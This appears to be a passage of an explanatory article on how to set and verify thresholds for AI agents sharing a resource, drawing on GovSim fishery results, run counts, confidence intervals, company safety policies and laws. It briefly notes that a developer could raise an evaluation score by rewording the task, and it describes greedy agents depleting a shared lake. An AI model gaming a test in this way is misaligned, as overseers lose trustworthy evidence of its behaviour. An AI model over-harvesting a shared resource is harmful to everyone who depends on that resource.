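The first factor is easy to forget when testing populations. Suppose that people fish 100 lakes, each with a 10% chance of collapse per year, and a collapse costs 500 tons. The expected loss is 100 × 0.1 × 500 = 5,000 tons. Agents might halve the risk per lake but be so cheap that their principals send them to 400 lakes. The expected loss would then be 400 × 0.05 × 500 = 10,000 tons. The agents beat people in every single run, and the total damage doubles. (The extra lakes also yield fish, which a full comparison would count.)

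This yardstick depends on a "before" figure that may be very uncertain. For global cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Few shared resources that agents use will have better records, and some will have none because no human group ever did the task at the same speed or scale.

### How many runs a threshold needs

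GPT-4o had the best survival rate in GovSim's 2024 results, with 8 successes in 15 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 27% to 79%, so a tester who required a survival rate of 50% could not tell from these runs whether GPT-4o met the requirement.

That interval is also calculated as if the 15 runs were alike, although GPT-4o did much better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios. In the fishery alone, it succeeded in all five runs, which gives an interval from 48% to 100%. Piatti and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so their repeated runs leave out some of the variation users would see with other settings.

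Counting individual decisions doesn't help. A twelve-month run with five agents contains 60 catches but only one result, which is whether the lake survives. Because the agents react to one another, treating their catches as 60 independent observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Many studies use five runs per condition. Suppose a model passes if the resource survives in more than half of its runs. The table shows how often a better and a worse model would pass.

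| Number of runs | Model with a true survival rate of 60% passes | Model with a true survival rate of 40% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With five runs, the test gives the wrong answer about a third of the time for either model.

Stricter requirements take more runs to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the survival rate is at least 90%, a tester needs 29 runs without a collapse, or 46 runs with one collapse. Showing that it is at least 99% takes 299 runs without a collapse. That many runs is feasible for small simulations but expensive for teams of agents that work for hours.

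A threshold on an average score can also separate models that the data do not reliably distinguish. In GovSim, an efficiency threshold of 50% would have passed GPT-4o (55.0%) and GPT-4-turbo (52.0%) and failed Claude 3 Opus (48.8%). The 95% margins are 12 points for GPT-4o and 18 points for the other two, so the data do not support treating the three models differently.

### Group size, wording and length

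More runs make a score more precise, but only for the conditions tested. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, groups of 64 agents did far worse than groups of four, so the same models could pass at one group size and fail at the other under the same limit.

Scores also depend on how the task is worded. Jin's *Multi-Agent Generative AI* reports that leading models chose the socially beneficial action in 62% of cases across thousands of high-stakes scenarios, and that the framing and order of the options could make outcomes worse. A developer could therefore raise a score by rewording the task, without changing how the model behaves for its users.

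Survival rates fall as runs get longer, so a required survival rate is only meaningful if the number of rounds is specified. A lake with a 3% risk of collapse each month has a 69% chance of surviving one year, a 48% chance of surviving two years and a 16% chance of surviving five. Differences may also be largest in long runs. Koster and colleagues stopped their games after 40 rounds, but predicted from simulations that games under the trained AI system would last 271 rounds on average.

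The score can also depend on when the test stops. Ostrom's subjects invested more and more until the pool's yield dropped, then cut back until it recovered, and repeated the cycle. A short test of the same group could end when the yield was high or when it was low.

One remedy is to require a pass in each of several conditions. This protects against a lucky choice of condition but makes unlucky failures more common. A group with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all. The tester should consider the whole set of tests when choosing the number of runs and the rule for failures.

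### From simulation to deployment

Even a precise score is useful only if it predicts what happens outside the test. A comparison with people shows how an average can mislead. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) repeated a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, replacing the people with language models in the same positions and with the same payoffs. Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation on a grid of 625 players, and the researchers continued with a version of Llama 4, which came closest to the human data.

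Like the people, the Llama 4 agents cooperated less and less at first and then levelled off. The table shows the average player's cooperation rate and the standard deviation across players, in percentage points.

| Network | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
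| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages are fairly close, but in three of the four cases the agents resembled one another much more than the people did. The agents also followed different rules. On the fixed grid, their response to cooperative neighbours after a defection was the opposite of the human one. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones but did not correct the rules. Because the researchers had selected the model for its agreement with the human averages, that agreement makes the agents look more like people than they are.

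Different rules matter as soon as conditions change, for example when a greedy newcomer joins two groups that had identical scores until then.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested whether language models can stand in for people, not whether a simulation of AI agents predicts how the same agents behave in use. Their result is directly relevant when the baseline is human, since agents that match people's score may still react differently to a shock, and when agents and people share a resource in deployment.

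Simulations can predict how real groups behave if researchers fit them to the right data. Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played several hundred of their games. The simulated results closely matched those of new human groups on total gains, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. A tester of AI agents could similarly fit a simulation to some logs from real deployments and check its predictions against the rest. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well multi-agent tests match real-world deployments.

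### What company policies and laws require

Most leading AI companies have published safety policies with thresholds, but these mainly concern what one model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in 2025. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

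The main companies track three kinds of risk: cyber attacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Their thresholds are hard to compare even within one category. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is based on the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's are based on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

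None of the thresholds in this comparison sets a minimum for a group's welfare, equality or survival time, or a maximum for its exploitability. The comparison covers only three companies and three kinds of risk, so such limits could still appear elsewhere in a company policy, a statute or the European Union's code of practice.

The broader rules that Anterola and colleagues describe could cover a group of agents only in some cases. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to define when severe risks from "a model or system" would be intolerable. A team of agents run by one company might count as a system, but agents that many customers send into the same market probably would not. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A population of agents could do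 that much damage, for example by bringing down a payment network. But a ruined local fishery would fall far below these thresholds, and unequal payoffs would not count as damage.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often set thresholds using words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. A limit on group outcomes that required "acceptable cooperation" would have the same problem.

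SB-53 could give a more specific limit some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that the law requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy. If a company wrote a minimum survival rate into its policy, missing that rate might count as a violation, although the law doesn't clearly define what counts as one.

Researchers who study groups of agents mostly ask for better tests before limits. Hammond and colleagues want tests of how well models cooperate, how easily others can exploit them and whether groups develop dangerous abilities that their members lack. They add that developers may need to test their agents together, since agents from different developers will meet in the real world, but that commercial secrecy discourages this. Governments could help through their AI safety institutes. Hammond and colleagues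 write that it remains to be seen what restrictions should entail and where they are feasible.

At a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues presented a position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. They argue that testers should evaluate a model together with the rules it operates under, and vary the group's members, the resource, how the rules are enforced and how damage is repaired after a failure. They also warn against simply maximising cooperation. In their poster, they treat the choice of metrics as an open question, since the number of possible groups quickly makes testing expensive.

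### Fixed limits, relative limits or none

The case for fixed limits is that everyone can see whether a group has met them. A company can plan for a known limit, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to relax the limit later without anyone noticing. Hammond and colleagues mention a precedent from financial markets, where circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too sharply.

A circuit breaker acts on the live system instead of predicting its behaviour from a test. In the fishery, it could stop each month's harvest once only 50 tons remain. If the five agents of run B ask for the whole lake every month, they will get 50 tons between them and the lake will refill. Over a year they will catch 600 tons, the same as the restrained agents of run A. The agents are as greedy as before, which supports the argument for testing models together with their rules. But a circuit breaker requires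 somebody who can measure the resource and stop the harvest. The operator of an online service can do both, but a market spread over many companies and countries may have nobody who can.

A fixed pass mark is harder to defend, because the right number changes with the group, the task and the length of the run. Ostrom noted that national agencies that imposed uniform rules on real forests, fisheries and irrigation systems often did worse than local users who wrote their own. She was writing about harvesting rules, but a uniform pass mark for software also assumes that very different resources need the same thing.

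Limits set relative to a baseline adapt to the setting. A rule that agents must do no worse than the people they replace makes sense for a fishery, a hospital rota or a computing budget, and nobody has to decide what level of efficiency is good in general. That comparison is also the one that matters to the people affected.

However, the baseline may be bad. Agents that matched Ostrom's subjects who had 25 tokens and did not communicate would destroy all the value of the pool. The baseline may also get worse over time. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors can weaken their standards together, and a rule that compares each model with the current average would allow the same decline. Fixing the baseline at a given date prevents this, although an old baseline gradually becomes less relevant to current conditions.

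A relative limit also needs more data, because both sides of the comparison are uncertain. With 15 runs on each side and survival rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 36 percentage points. A tester would need about 390 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

The third position is to publish the scores and set no limit yet. Its supporters can point out that researchers are still working out how groups of agents fail, and that a pass mark based on weak evidence could falsely reassure people. Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number in one field, biological weapons, because they found the evidence too weak to support one. They listed what was missing instead.

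The drawback is that nobody has to act on a bad score. A developer that publishes a survival rate of 20% can release the model anyway, and a more careful competitor gains nothing from its care. Publication puts pressure on developers only if customers or regulators read the results and can respond.

The evidence so far supports different standards for different outcomes. A resource's survival is the best candidate for a fixed limit, because collapse is easy to recognise and often hard to reverse. Welfare and equality scores can be judged against those of the people who did the task before, as long as those people managed it reasonably well. Exploitability scores are only lower bounds, so testers should publish them without a pass mark.

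A usable limit for the fishery might then require no collapse in 29 runs of 24 months each, with the end date hidden from the agents. The runs would cover groups of 5 and of 50, with a suitably larger lake for the larger group, both with and without a greedy newcomer. The agents would also have to catch at least as much in total as the people who fished there before. The principals and the regulator would have to justify every number in that rule, and 29 runs without a collapse would still be consistent with a collapse in up to one run in ten.
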